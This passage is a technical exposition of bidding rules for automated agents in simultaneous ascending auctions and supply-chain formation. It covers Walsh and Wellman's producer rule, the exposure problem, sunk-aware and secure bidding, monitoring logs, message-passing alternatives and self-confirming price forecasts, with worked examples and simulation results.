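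The auctions run without central coordination, and messages may take any length of time to arrive. Each quote sent to an agent therefore includes the number of the last bid the auction has received from that agent, and the agent ignores any quote that does not reflect its latest bid. Otherwise a producer might treat its output as sold when the auction had received only an older, cheaper offer. Bidding ends when no messages are on their way and no agent would change an offer.

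### The rules for consumers and producers

A consumer bids straightforwardly for a single item, with δb as the increment. Its rule differs slightly from the earlier one because it starts by offering zero for every good it could use and still bids when it can only break even.

A producer has to coordinate its buying with its selling.

1. Offer zero for each input.
2. After receiving a first quote for every input, estimate what each one will cost. If the producer is winning the input, its perceived cost is the current price. Otherwise it is the ask price or the current price plus δb, whichever is higher.
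3. Offer the output for the production cost plus the perceived costs of all inputs.
4. Whenever the perceived costs rise, raise the output offer to the new total, or by δs if that is more.
5. Raise the offer for an input by δb only when losing that input and winning the sale of the output.

If β is the producer's last output offer, κ its production cost and ĉ(g) the perceived cost of input g, the new output offer is

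max(β + δs, κ + Σ ĉ(g)).

Walsh and Wellman leave κ out of the formula in their main text. But they explain there that the producer tries to recover its production cost, and they include κ in one of the proofs in the appendix. Anyone programming the rule should include it too. Without it, Carol would offer her cake for the price of the ingredients and could lose the $3 it costs her to bake it.

Walsh and Wellman illustrate one step of the rule with a producer that makes good C from goods A and B. The numbers in the example are consistent with a production cost of zero. The buying increment is 1 and the selling increment is at most 2.

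| Good | Price | Ask price | Producer's current offer | Status | Next offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (input) | 1 | 2 | 2 | winning | stay at 2 |
| B (input) | 2 | 4 | 1 | losing | 2 |
| C (output) | – | – | 3 | winning | 5 |

The producer is winning A, so the perceived cost of A is its price, 1. It is losing B, so the perceived cost of B is 4, the larger of the ask price and the price plus 1. The producer therefore needs 5 for C. It raises its offer for B by only one unit, to 2, although that will probably not be enough to win B. Bidding up slowly lets the producer stop sooner if it loses its sale of C.

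In the cake market with increments of $1, Alice offers flour for $1, Bob offers it for $2 and Eve offers eggs for $1. Carol starts by offering zero for both ingredients. The first quotes show an ask price of $1 for each, so she offers her cake for $3 + $1 + $1 = $5. Dave raises his offer a dollar at a time until it reaches $5 and he wins the cake. Carol waits until then to raise her offers for flour and eggs to $1, which wins both. Nobody wants to bid again. Dave gains $2, everyone else breaks even, and the total value is the highest possible.

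The rule extends easily to some other kinds of producer. A producer that can make several units can bid as if it were several identical producers. One that can choose between two kinds of an input can switch to whichever is currently cheaper.

### How long the bidding lasts

Walsh and Wellman prove that bidding always stops after a finite number of bids. Consumers never offer more than their values, which limits what every producer further up the chain can earn. A producer that cannot sell its output stops raising its input offers. No agent ever offers more than R + 2φδb for an input, where R is the highest value any consumer has for a good and φ is the number of producers in the longest chain leading to a consumer.

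Bidding can still take a very long time, because the number of bids can double with every stage of production. Suppose a seller offers a raw material for $2, two producers each turn it into a different part, and a third producer assembles the parts. The two part makers raise their prices from zero to $2, but the assembler may receive news of one price rise before the other. It then makes two offers, first $2 and then $4. If two more part makers use its product and supply a second assembler, that assembler may make up to four offers, and a third up to eight. The number of bids does not double in this way if all agents receive messages at the same time.

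Most of these extra bids do not affect the outcome. Once the consumers and active producers no longer want to change their offers, prices and purchases are final, even if inactive producers are still bidding. Walsh and Wellman show that the number of bids consumers and active producers make before this point is at most polynomial in the size of the network and the highest consumer value. The agents can detect this state by exchanging messages with their neighbours, so an operator can close the auctions then without waiting for inactive producers to finish.

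### When the outcome is good

The outcome is an approximate competitive equilibrium exactly when no inactive producer has bought an input at a positive price. Such stranded producers are the only possible cause of a deviation from equilibrium larger than a few increments. If there are none, each consumer is within δb of its best possible surplus, and each producer is similarly close to its own best choice.

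Walsh and Wellman can then limit the loss in total value by adding up the surpluses, much as in the bound for buyers of single items. The loss is at most

Σ (n(i)δb + δs) + cδb,

where the sum runs over all producers i, n(i) is the number of inputs producer i needs, and c is the number of consumers. In the greedy-bad network, the seven producers need seven inputs in total and there is one consumer. With both increments at $0.01, the loss is at most 15 cents. But if P6 ends up with a single useless input, this guarantee no longer applies.

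For example, P6 starts out as the cheaper supplier of good 5, so it makes the sale and begins raising its offers for goods 2, 3 and 4. P7's bids then push up the price of good 4, so P6 has to charge more for good 5 and loses the sale to P5. Nobody else wants good 3, so nobody outbids P6 for it. In one run that Walsh and Wellman describe, P6 has to pay $1 for good 3, which P3 spent $1 making and nobody uses.

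In some networks, no prices can support the best allocation. Suppose the consumer in the greedy-bad network values good 6 at only $9. Production through P5 is worthwhile because it costs $7. P1 and P2 must cover their costs, so good 5 has to sell for at least $6. P3 stays out of production only if good 3 costs no more than $1. P6 then stays out only if good 4 costs at least $4. P7 must therefore pay at least $10 for its inputs, which is more than the consumer will pay for good 6. The same problem arises for any consumer value between $7 and $10.

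Walsh and Wellman prove that equilibrium prices can fail to exist only if at least one producer needs several inputs and there is more than one route through the network between some pair of goods or agents. In the greedy-bad network, for example, good 4 reaches P7 both directly and through P6.

Even when equilibrium prices exist, the bidding rule may fail to find them. The original rule is sure to reach an approximate equilibrium if the network is a tree, meaning it has at most one consumer and no more than one route between any two points. In a tree, each input has only one possible buyer, so nobody can bid up a producer's costs. For example, Carol's perceived cost of flour is $1 both before and after she wins it. She never has to change the price of her cake, and she cannot lose her sale once she has made it.

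A small change to the rule makes it safe for producers with only one input. Suppose such a producer has a winning offer to sell its output for $3 when its input becomes more expensive. Under the original rule, because the $3 offer is winning, the producer raises its output offer to $5 and its input offer at the same time. If it then wins the input but nobody buys the output at $5, it has bought an input for a product it can't sell. Under what Walsh and Wellman call the safe variant, the producer first raises its output offer to $5, and raises its input offer only if the new output offer is winning. With this variant, the result is always an approximate equilibrium if every producer has at most one input. However, bidding can take longer, since news of a higher price may have to travel to the consumer and back.

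The safe variant does not protect a producer that needs several inputs, because the producer may win one input and then lose its sale while still bidding for the others. Walsh and Wellman know of no rule that always protects such a producer, apart from useless ones such as never bidding.

Sometimes the agents cannot form a working chain. If there is at most one route between any two points, some chain will form as long as a consumer's value is high enough, though it may leave producers stranded. In other networks, no value is high enough. Walsh and Wellman give an example in which a chain can form only if the buying increment is at least 40 and the selling increment is zero, and even then success depends on the order in which messages arrive. Finding any feasible chain is an NP-complete problem, so no known fast method works for every network, and a simple bidding rule is unlikely to provide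 one.

On a tree, Contract Net and the auctions both give good results if agents bid their true costs. Contract Net does better in one special case, when producers need several units of the same input. It still finds the best allocation because it can pay each supplier a different price. An auction charges everyone the same price for a good, and there may be no single price that works.

### Results on six simulated networks

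Walsh and Wellman tested the rule on six networks. They drew each producer's cost at random between 0 and 1, and set each consumer's value so that serving that consumer alone would be worthwhile in 90% of cases. They left out cases in which the best allocation was worth nothing. Both increments were 0.01. They ran 3,220 cases on the network called "simple" and, on each of the others, 100 cases of each type that occurred (with or without equilibrium prices).

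They measured efficiency as the value of the outcome divided by the highest possible value, so 1 is perfect and a negative number means production costs exceeded the value to consumers. They also recalculated efficiency after allowing stranded producers to cancel their purchases.

| Network | Equilibrium prices exist? | Mean efficiency | Mean efficiency with cancellation | Optimal outcomes | Optimal outcomes with cancellation |
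|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | yes | 0.997 | 0.997 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Bigger | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 96% | 100% |
| Many-cons | yes | 0.120 | 0.996 | 17% | 98% |
| Unbalanced | yes | 0.867 | 0.990 | 87% | 98% |
| Unbalanced | no | −20.080 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Two-cons | yes | 0.733 | 0.986 | 83% | 97% |
| Two-cons | no | 0.268 | 0.686 | 4% | 4% |
| Greedy-bad | yes | −5.320 | 0.990 | 75% | 99% |
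| Greedy-bad | no | −18.230 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

The rule did well on "simple", which is a tree, and on "bigger", which has many possible chains. More surprisingly, producers were stranded in most runs of "many-cons", a network with several consumers, although equilibrium prices always exist there. The rule can therefore be unreliable even when equilibrium prices exist.

Cancellation helped much less when equilibrium prices did not exist. On "unbalanced" and "greedy-bad", it only raised efficiency to zero, because the bidding had not produced a working chain and nothing was left once the stranded producers cancelled. On "two-cons", the agents usually formed a chain, but not the best one.

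The large negative averages can be misleading. In the greedy-bad example above, equilibrium prices fail to exist only when the best allocation creates less than $3 of value, so a modest waste of inputs can be many times larger than the gain. The average of −5.320 for greedy-bad with equilibrium prices comes largely from a single very bad run, while three quarters of the runs were optimal.

A later replication supports the general pattern but not the exact size of these losses. Winsper and Chli (2011), in *Decentralized Supply Chain Formation using Max-Sum Loopy Belief Propagation*, reimplemented the auctions and ran 100 cases of each type. Mean efficiency on the many-cons network was 0.174, rising to 1.000 with cancellation. On the unbalanced network without equilibrium prices, it was −4.224, compared with Walsh and Wellman's −20.080, and cancellation raised it to 0.066. They attributed the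 differences to the small number of runs.

Producers try only to break even under this rule, but they often made a profit. Competing buyers can push the price of a good above what its producer asked for. With cancellation, producers received about 46% of the available surplus on two-cons with equilibrium prices and 36% on many-cons. Without cancellation, producers on many-cons lost money on average, and their combined losses equaled about half of the available surplus.

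All of these results assume that every agent follows the rule, which Walsh and Wellman consider plausible mainly when there are many agents.

### Letting stranded producers cancel

After bidding stops, Walsh and Wellman let each stranded producer cancel any purchase it would have to pay for. If this strands its supplier, the supplier can cancel its own purchases, and so on up the chain. The remaining contracts go through at the prices already set. In the greedy-bad example, P6 cancels its order for good 3, so P3 doesn't spend $1 making it.

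No agent can lose money under this arrangement, but some lose sales they had been counting on. If a supplier with a cost of $1 has sold a part for $4 and the buyer cancels before work starts, the supplier loses a profit of $3. It may also have missed a chance to sell to someone else, since the auctions have closed. A supplier that had already bought machinery or turned down other work could lose more, but the model does not include such costs.

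Walsh and Wellman also expect that producers would bid more aggressively if they could cancel without paying. Someone would have to check that only stranded producers cancel, and not those that have found a better deal. Walsh and Wellman suggest charging a penalty to discourage unnecessary cancellations, and perhaps using it to compensate the suppliers who lose their sales. But a producer stranded through no fault of its own would lose money again, so the size of the penalty matters. They did not test any particular penalty.

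If the market's contracts don't allow cancellation, the results without cancellation are the relevant ones for the owner of an agent that needs several inputs.

### Exchanging messages instead of bids

Later researchers kept Walsh and Wellman's networks but replaced the auctions with belief propagation, in which neighbours repeatedly exchange estimates until they settle on a joint plan. Winsper and Chli give each participant a list of possible states. In the cake market, Carol could buy flour from Alice, buy it from Bob, or do nothing. If she buys flour, she also buys eggs from Eve and sells the cake to Dave. Each participant estimates how much each of its neighbours' states would add to the total cost and sends them those estimates. Carol learns that using Alice's flour adds 1, using Bob's adds 2 and using Eve's eggs adds 1, while selling to Dave subtracts 7. With her own cost of 3, the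 totals are −2 with Alice, −1 with Bob and 0 for doing nothing, so she chooses Alice.

In longer chains, participants pass on what they have learned, so everyone affected by a distant shortage gradually learns of it. Since the method does not rely on finding a price for each good, it can work when equilibrium prices do not exist. The table gives some of the mean efficiencies that Winsper and Chli report.

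| Network | Equilibrium prices exist? | Belief propagation | Auctions | Auctions with cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-cons | no | 1.000 | 0.215 | 0.543 |
| Unbalanced | no | 0.944 | −4.224 | 0.066 |
| Greedy-bad | no | 1.000 | −3.316 | 0.047 |
| Many-cons | yes | 1.000 | 0.174 | 1.000 |
| Bigger | yes | 0.941 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Huge | yes | 0.646 | 0.908 | 0.911 |

Belief propagation finds the best allocation whenever the links between participants form no loops. If the links do form loops, a participant may receive its own information back from a neighbour and count it twice. This is why belief propagation did worse than the auctions on "huge", a network with six tiers of producers and many loops.

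It can also require a lot of memory. In 2012, Penya-Alba, Cerquides and colleagues pointed out in *A Scalable Message-Passing Algorithm for Supply Chain Formation* that Winsper and Chli's lists of states grow exponentially. A producer with three possible suppliers for its one input and three possible customers has 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 states. If it needs a second input that also has three suppliers, it has 28. They replaced the list with a separate yes-or-no decision for each possible trade, so memory use grows only in proportion to the number of trading partners. In markets of up to 500 participants, their method used as little as a hundred-thousandth of the memory and found supply chains worth up to twice as much.

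Two years later, in *Exploiting Max-Sum for the Decentralized Assembly of High-Valued Supply Chains*, Penya-Alba, Cerquides and colleagues (2014) returned to using a mediator for each good, as in an auction. Each participant decides only whether to take part, and exchanges a single number with each mediator. They compared this method, called CHAINME, with Walsh and Wellman's auctions on networks of 50 goods and 40 to 500 participants, allowing cancellation in both. With 500 participants, CHAINME found the best allocation in more than 70% of cases and the auctions almost never did, but the auctions' typical result was only slightly less valuable.

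The difference in communication was much greater. The auctions needed up to 10,000 times as many rounds and at least 1,000 times as much data as CHAINME. However, the auctions always stopped, whereas CHAINME failed to settle in up to about 30% of the largest cases, and Penya-Alba and colleagues had to cut it off after 250 rounds.

CHAINME chooses who trades but does not set payments, which its designers leave for later work. Under Winsper and Chli's payment rule, each active producer receives its stated cost, including a fixed profit margin, plus what it paid for inputs. But a producer can gain by overstating its cost, as long as it does not price itself out of the chain. Other researchers have designed supply-chain auctions in which honest bidding is best, though these auctions lose some efficiency.

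A company coordinating its own departments may not care about payments, and it can have every department run the same program. For such a company, CHAINME looks like the better choice, especially if producers need several inputs. Independent firms need to agree on prices, and Walsh and Wellman's auctions give them a way to do that. An agent that joins an existing market has to place bids, since belief propagation works only if the other participants use it too.

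## Bundles: winning items the agent cannot use, and repairs based on current prices

A producer left with an input it cannot use is one case of the exposure problem. A buyer that needs several items together runs the same risk and, unlike Walsh and Wellman's producers in that position, usually cannot cancel a purchase. The earlier two-agent market from Wellman and colleagues shows how a buyer can end up with an item it cannot use. Agent 1 wants only one item and values either at 20. Agent 2 values the pair at 30 and a single item at nothing.

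Suppose both agents bid straightforwardly in increments of 1. In the first round, agent 1 bids on item 1, agent 2 bids on both items, and agent 1 happens to win the tie for item 1.

| Round | New bid | Item 1 afterwards | Item 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both agents bid 1 on item 1, agent 2 bids 1 on item 2 | agent 1 at 1 | agent 2 at 1 |
| 2 | agent 2 bids 2 on item 1 | agent 2 at 2 | agent 2 at 1 |
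| 3 | agent 1 bids 2 on item 2 | agent 2 at 2 | agent 1 at 2 |
| 4 | agent 2 bids 3 on item 2 | agent 2 at 2 | agent 2 at 3 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 27 | agent 1 bids 14 on item 2 | agent 2 at 14 | agent 1 at 14 |
| 28 | agent 2 bids 15 on item 2 | agent 2 at 14 | agent 2 at 15 |
| 29 | agent 1 bids 15 on item 1 | agent 1 at 15 | agent 2 at 15 |

Agent 2 would now have to bid 16 to get item 1 back, bringing the cost of the pair to 31, so it stops bidding. Each agent has one item at a price of 15. The total value is 20, but it would have been 30 if agent 2 had received both items, and agent 2 has paid 15 for an item it cannot use. If agent 2 wins the opening tie instead, agent 1 pays 14 rather than 15, but agent 2 still loses 15.

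This market has no competitive equilibrium prices, because agent 2 will not pay the 40 needed to keep agent 1 out. The same is true for any number of items m if one agent values any single item at v and another needs all m and values them together at more than v but less than m × v.

The loss can grow without limit in larger examples. Suppose there are ten items, agent 1 still values any one of them at 20, and agent 2 values only the full set, at 190. Agent 1 keeps bidding on whichever item is cheapest, and prices climb together to about 19. Agent 2 then gives up, holding nine useless items and owing about 170 for them. The total value is 20 instead of the possible 190.

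Agents can suffer unlimited losses with only two items if both want the pair. *Welfare and Rationality Guarantees for the Simultaneous Multiple-Round Ascending Auction* (Bousquet, Cai and Vetta, 2015) gives an example in which two identical bidders value a single item at 1 and the pair at a large amount, say 100. Both bid on both items in the first round, and with probability one half each wins one of them. Each then outbids the other on the item it lacks, so they swap items every round until both prices reach 50. Each then owes 50 for an item worth 1. Equilibrium prices exist (50 for each item, with either bidder taking both), but the bidders miss the equilibrium allocation because the first round randomly split the items between them.

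### Counting held items at less than their full price

When agent 2 stops after round 29, it compares a surplus of −1 from completing the pair with a surplus of zero from buying nothing. But it already holds the high bid on item 2, and unless another agent outbids it, it will pay 15 whatever it does next. The straightforward rule wrongly treats the full price of a held item as avoidable, when the agent avoids that price only if a rival outbids it. If the chance of that is one in five, the agent avoids only a fifth of the price on average.

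Wellman and colleagues describe a repair they call sunk-aware bidding. It changes only the perceived price ρ(j) and leaves the other steps of the bidding rule alone:

ρ(j) = k × p(j) if the agent is winning item j,

ρ(j) = p(j) + ε if it is not.

The number k lies between 0 and 1 and can be read roughly as the agent's estimate of the chance that a rival will outbid it on a held item. The rule is straightforward bidding when k = 1, while at k = 0 the agent is fully sunk-aware and treats everything it holds as already paid for. Agents that want only one item keep k = 1 because they never regret a purchase under straightforward bidding.

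In the example, a fully sunk-aware agent 2 keeps bidding past 15 because it treats item 2 as free, item 1 would cost it 16, and the pair is worth 30. It continues until agent 1 drops out. Wellman and colleagues put the final prices at 21 and 20, for a loss of 11, which assumes that agent 1 still bids when it can only break even. Under the tie-breaking rule given earlier, agent 1 drops out a little sooner, and agent 2 pays 20 and 19, for a loss of 9. Both losses are smaller than 15, but agent 2 would have lost nothing if it had never bid.

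The best k depends heavily on the rival. The next table shows agent 2's final surplus when we repeat the run above with different choices of k for agent 2 and change how much a single item is worth to agent 1.

| k | Agent 1's value is 12 | Agent 1's value is 16 | Agent 1's value is 20 | Agent 1's value is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| 0.8 | 7 | −1 | −17 | −17 |
| 0.6 | 7 | −1 | −19 | −19 |
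| 0.5 | 7 | −1 | −9 | −20 |
| 0 | 7 | −1 | −9 | −29 |

A sunk-aware agent reduces its loss from 15 to 1 if its rival is about to quit, but nearly doubles its loss if the rival keeps bidding. An intermediate k can do worse than either extreme. For example, when agent 1's value is 20, an agent with k = 0.6 keeps bidding until it owes 19, but stops one bid short of winning the pair.

### Choosing k, and what current prices leave out

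In 2005, Daniel Reeves and colleagues looked for good values of k in simulated markets for time slots. Each agent had a job that needed a certain number of slots, so an agent that needed three and won two got nothing. Jobs were worth less the later they finished. The researchers looked for equilibrium values of k, where no agent would gain on average by switching to another k while the rest kept theirs. They also allowed agents to choose between several values of k at random. According to the summary in *Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions*, different distributions of job lengths and job values led to qualitatively different equilibrium values of k.

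So there is no standard k for designers to copy. They have to choose it by simulating the market in question, which requires assumptions about what the other bidders want. The finished agent uses only current quotes, but its k depends on those assumptions and may be a bad choice if the mix of bidders changes.

The deeper problem is that agent 2 cannot learn what it needs to know from the price quotes. With both prices at 15, it sees the same quotes whether agent 1 will quit at the next bid or continue to 29. The quotes can also leave out a rival's budget. *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with budget and eligibility constraints* (Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux, 2023) gives an example in which one bidder values either of two items at 12, and another values only the pair, at 20, and can spend at most 16. If the first bidder's budget is 7, the second should bid straightforwardly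 and will get both items, but if it is 8, the second should stay out because it would run out of money holding only one. The opening prices are the same in both cases.

An agent that started with a correct forecast that the two prices would total at least 30 would not have bid, which is the reason for adding price forecasts to the rule. A designer who wants to use only current prices can instead forbid the agent to take the risk.

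### Secure bidding

Bousquet and colleagues call a bid secure if every subset of the items the agent is winning or bidding on is worth at least what that subset would cost. If H is the set of items the agent holds and T the set it wants to bid on, the condition is

v(X) ≥ p(X) for every X contained in H ∪ T,

where p(X) adds up current prices for held items and ask prices for new ones. The condition has to cover every subset because rivals may outbid the agent on any of the items and leave it with the rest. An agent whose bids are all secure cannot end the auction with a loss, whatever anyone else does.

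Suppose an agent values A or B alone at 10 and the pair at 26. It can securely bid up to 10 on each. If both ask prices are 11, the pair would bring a surplus of 4, but the agent cannot bid for it securely because it might win only one item, at a loss of 1. Checking a bid on ten items can involve 1,023 nonempty subsets, which a program can handle easily.

Bousquet and colleagues prove that no weaker condition is safe, even though rivals will not usually conspire to leave the agent with the worst possible subset. Whenever an agent makes an insecure bid, there could be rivals who fit everything it has seen so far and will cause it a loss. They stop bidding on the overpriced subset and keep raising every other price until the agent gives up on the rest. These rivals need not be malicious or reckless, because the proof holds even if they bid only securely themselves. With an extra technical condition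 on past prices, it also holds if they all choose their most profitable secure bids.

Secure bidding also comes with a guarantee on total value, which depends on how strong the complementarities are. A valuation is submodular if an item never adds more value to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. It is α-near-submodular if the item may add more to the larger set, but at most α times as much. For the agent above, the first item adds 10 and the second adds 16, so α is 1.6. If every agent's valuation is α-near-submodular, all values are multiples of the bid increment, and each agent makes its most profitable secure bid in every round, then the final allocation is worth at least

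1 / (1 + α)

of the best possible total. That comes to a half for submodular values, a third for α = 2, and about 38% for α = 1.6.

The proof resembles the adding-up argument for single-item buyers. Suppose that when bidding stops, an agent holds a set H, and the best allocation would also have given it an item x. The agent is not bidding on x for one of two reasons. Either x would add no more than its price to the value of H, or the bid would be insecure because x and some subset Q of H would together cost more than they are worth. In the second case, Q alone is worth at least its price, so x must add less than its price to the value of Q. In both cases, x adds at most its price to the value of some subset of H, and therefore at most α times its price to the value of any set containing H. Summing over all agents and items shows that the total value of the best allocation exceeds the actual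 total V by at most α times the sum of all the prices. That sum is at most V because no agent pays more than its items are worth, so the best total is at most V + αV.

This guarantee is much weaker than the one for substitutes, where straightforward bidding loses at most one increment per item. Sunk-aware bidding is a fairer comparison. Bousquet and colleagues also study agents that maximise their gain while taking the items they hold as given, which amounts to setting k = 0. These agents achieve the same guarantee of 1 / (1 + α), but they may have to pay up to α times what their items are worth. The agent with the pair worth 26 would bid up to 15 for A while holding B. If a rival then took B, the agent would lose 5. Secure bidding therefore does as well for the market in the worst case as full sunk-awareness, without risk to the bidder.

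With strong complements, the guarantee is empty. A single item is worth nothing to agent 2 in the opening example, so even a first bid of 1 is insecure, as it is for the traveller who needs two flights. Under secure bidding, neither bids at all. In a case adapted from Bousquet and colleagues, two bidders each want a different item, worth $1 to them, while a third values either item at 50 cents and the pair at $100. The third has to drop out at 50 cents, so the total value is $2 rather than the possible $100.

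α can also be unlimited when the complementarity looks mild. The computing job from the first section, which can run in two slow slots or one fast slot, is an instance. To an agent that already has the fast slot, one slow slot adds nothing, but a second slow slot adds 5. No finite α covers a step from nothing to 5. A designer should therefore calculate α from the actual valuation before relying on the guarantee.

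Activity rules create a further problem. Pacaud and colleagues use a simple version in which the number of items an agent is winning or bidding on cannot rise from one round to the next. An agent that starts by bidding only on the fast slot therefore cannot switch to the two slow ones if the fast slot becomes expensive, even if bids on both would be secure. Secure bidding tends to produce bids on small sets, so the agent loses eligibility quickly, and Bousquet and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the best strategy in auctions with such rules. Bidders sometimes protect their eligibility by "parking", which means bidding on items they do not want. But a parked bid on an item worth less than its price is insecure, because the agent may win it.

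Secure bidding is the better default of the two repairs when there are no activity rules and the complementarities are modest. It needs no tuning, and its worst result is to win nothing. For perfect complements, a designer has to choose between staying out of the auction, using price forecasts and accepting some risk, and finding an auction that allows all-or-nothing bids on packages.

### Signs of exposure in an auction log

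After every round, an agent's log should record both the surplus the agent would have if bidding ended immediately and the lowest surplus it could have from any subset of the items it holds. The second figure comes from the secure-bidding test, which an agent can use for monitoring even if it does not bid securely. Agent 2's figures in the run at the start of this section show why the first figure is not enough.

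| After round | Agent 2 holds | Surplus if bidding ended now | Lowest surplus from any subset held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | item 1 at 2, item 2 at 1 | 27 | −2 |
| 27 | item 1 at 14 | −14 | −14 |
| 28 | item 1 at 14, item 2 at 15 | 1 | −15 |
| 29 | item 2 at 15 | −15 | −15 |

The first figure rises and falls and is still positive one round before the end. The second gets steadily worse. The owner could have set a limit on it in advance, say −5, at which the agent stops adding to its commitments and asks for instructions. Such a limit works best early, because stopping does not get rid of an expensive, useless item the agent already holds.

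Another sign is that the agent holds an item it would no longer choose. As the discussion of substitutes showed, this never happens to an agent that bids straightforwardly for substitutes. If it happens even once, either the valuation contains a complementarity the designer overlooked or the program has a bug. For a sunk-aware agent, the sign to look for is a bid that would bring the total cost of a bundle above its value. From then on, the agent is only trying to reduce a loss.

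If an auction publishes who placed each bid, the log also contains evidence about rivals. *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with incomplete information* (Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux, 2024) adds up all of a rival's bids in each round, including the ones it is already winning. A bidder cannot commit more than its budget, so the largest total is a lower bound on the rival's budget. If a rival has had $400 at stake in one round, an agent should not count on it running out of money at $300. An agent that uses this bound is no longer memoryless, but the calculation is simple.

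Pacaud and colleagues measure exposure over many auctions in two ways. Exposure frequency is the share of auctions in which the agent makes a loss. Expected exposure is the agent's total losses divided by the number of auctions it entered, including the profitable ones. An agent whose losses total $600 over 100 auctions has an expected exposure of $6, whether it lost $10 in each of 60 auctions or $600 in one. An owner who could not survive a single loss of $600 needs both numbers, and probably the largest loss as well.

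The 2023 study simulated 1,000 auctions of eleven items among four bidders, with random values that could make items substitutes or complements, limited budgets and the simple activity rule. When all four bid straightforwardly, their average surplus was negative, so they would have done better not to bid. The 2024 study used nine items and three bidders who did not know each other's values or budgets. There, too, straightforward bidders made losses more often, and larger ones on average, than agents that simulated many possible continuations of the auction before each bid.

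## Adding price forecasts, and testing rules against each other in simulation

Opening prices are low and a poor guide to final prices, which is a problem for a buyer that needs several items together. A price forecast helps, but the agent is then no longer myopic, and its designer has to find a forecast good enough to bid on. Wellman and colleagues proposed two forecasting rules and simulated them against straightforward and sunk-aware bidding. Both new rules keep the four steps of straightforward bidding and change only the perceived price ρ(j).

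### Bidding on a single forecast price

Let f(j) be the agent's forecast, made before the auction, of the price at which item j will close. Prices in an ascending auction never fall, so once the current price passes the forecast, the agent uses the current price instead:

ρ(j) = max(f(j), p(j)) if the agent is winning item j,

ρ(j) = max(f(j), p(j) + ε) if it is not.

A forecast of zero for every item gives straightforward bidding. Agents that want only one item ignore the forecast and bid straightforwardly.

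A correct forecast can keep an agent out of an auction in which it would lose money, as in the traveller's case, but a forecast can also be too low or too high. In the earlier market, agent 2 values a pair of items at 30 and agent 1 wants just one of them. If agent 2 forecasts 12 for each item, it enters, because 24 is less than 30. Once both prices pass 12, the forecast no longer affects its bids, so against a rival who values an item at 20, it loses 15, as a straightforward bidder would. If it forecasts 16 for each item, it stays out, which is the right decision against the same rival but gives up a surplus of 7 against one who would have quit at 12.

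### Bidding on a range of possible prices

Suppose an item is equally likely to close at 10 or 30. An agent with a single forecast of 20 keeps using that number until the price passes 20. An agent whose forecast includes both prices can infer, as soon as the price passes 10, that the item will close at 30, and it may be able to quit before committing much money.

The second rule therefore starts with a probability for every possible closing price. As the current price rises, the agent rules out all lower closing prices and scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion. Writing P(j) for the uncertain closing price, and with an increment of 1, the perceived price is

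ρ(j) = (chance of being outbid) × E[P(j) given P(j) ≥ p(j) + 2] if the agent is winning item j,

ρ(j) = E[P(j) given P(j) ≥ p(j) + 1] if it is not,

where E stands for the average. The chance of being outbid is the probability that the item closes above its current price. The first line has p(j) + 2 because a rival who outbids the agent will hold the item at p(j) + 1 or more, and the agent would have to bid at least one unit higher to get it back.

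Suppose the current price is 10, and the item has a 60% chance of closing at 10, a 20% chance of closing at 12 and a 20% chance of closing at 14. The forecasting agent's perceived price is 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 if it is winning the item and 13 if it is not. A straightforward bidder would use 10 and 11, respectively. The forecasting agent is therefore more willing to build on an item it is winning and more cautious about one it is not. While it is winning, it acts like a sunk-aware agent with k = 0.52, but it derives k from the forecast and adjusts it as the price rises, so nobody has to tune it by hand.

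The agent forecasts each item's price separately to keep the computation simple. If two items tend to be expensive together, a surprisingly high price for one should raise the forecast for the other, but under this rule it does not. The rule also leaves out the agent's own effect on prices.

### Where the forecast comes from

If the same items have been on sale before, the agent can use their past closing prices. Otherwise the designer has to simulate the market, which requires assuming a distribution for rivals' values, such as "each rival's job is equally likely to need anything from one to five time slots". The designer doesn't need to know any particular rival's values.

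In the easiest simulation, every agent bids straightforwardly. The average closing prices serve as a single forecast, and the full record serves as a distribution. Another approach is to estimate competitive equilibrium prices. A program raises the price of any item that more than one agent wants and lowers the price of any item that nobody wants, in smaller and smaller steps. Wellman and colleagues either did this for many random draws of the agents' values and averaged the results, or did it once for average demand. Since equilibrium prices may not exist, they stopped after a set number of steps and used the prices they had reached.

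A forecast can work badly when everyone uses it. In the simulations by Pacaud and colleagues, auctions in which all three bidders relied on the forecast from average demand sold only 61% of the items. Similarly, if every agent adopts a forecast based on straightforward bidding, nobody is bidding straightforwardly any more, so the closing prices are likely to differ from the forecast.

### Self-confirming forecasts

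Wellman and colleagues call a forecast self-confirming if it is correct when every agent uses it to bid. If the forecast gives a single price for each item, those prices must equal the average closing prices over random draws of the agents' values. If it gives a probability distribution, the closing prices must follow that distribution. In practice, they required only that each item's distribution be correct on its own, even if the prices of different items were correlated.

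They searched for such forecasts by repeated simulation.

1. Start with any forecast, for example that every price up to some maximum is equally likely.
2. Simulate a large number of auctions, a million in their case, with new random values each time and every agent bidding on the current forecast.
3. Compare the closing prices with the forecast. If they are close enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, use the new closing prices as the forecast and go back to step 2.
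5. If the forecast has not settled after a set number of passes, return the average of the last few.

The forecast passes their test of closeness if, for every item and every price, its probability that the item closes at or below that price is within one percentage point of the simulated frequency.

The main test market was a scheduling market with five agents and five time slots, similar to those used to choose k for sunk-aware bidding. Each agent's job was equally likely to need any number of slots from one to five. The value of finishing by each deadline was a random number between 1 and 50, adjusted so that finishing later was never worth more. The forecast settled after six passes, and *Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* gives the resulting prices.

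| Time slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean closing price | 10.8 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Early slots cost more because they let a job finish sooner. An agent whose job needs all five slots faces a forecast total price of about 25, so it does not bid unless the finished job is worth more than that. The procedure also produced self-confirming forecasts in 21 other scheduling markets, with three to nine agents and three to seven slots, in at most eleven passes.

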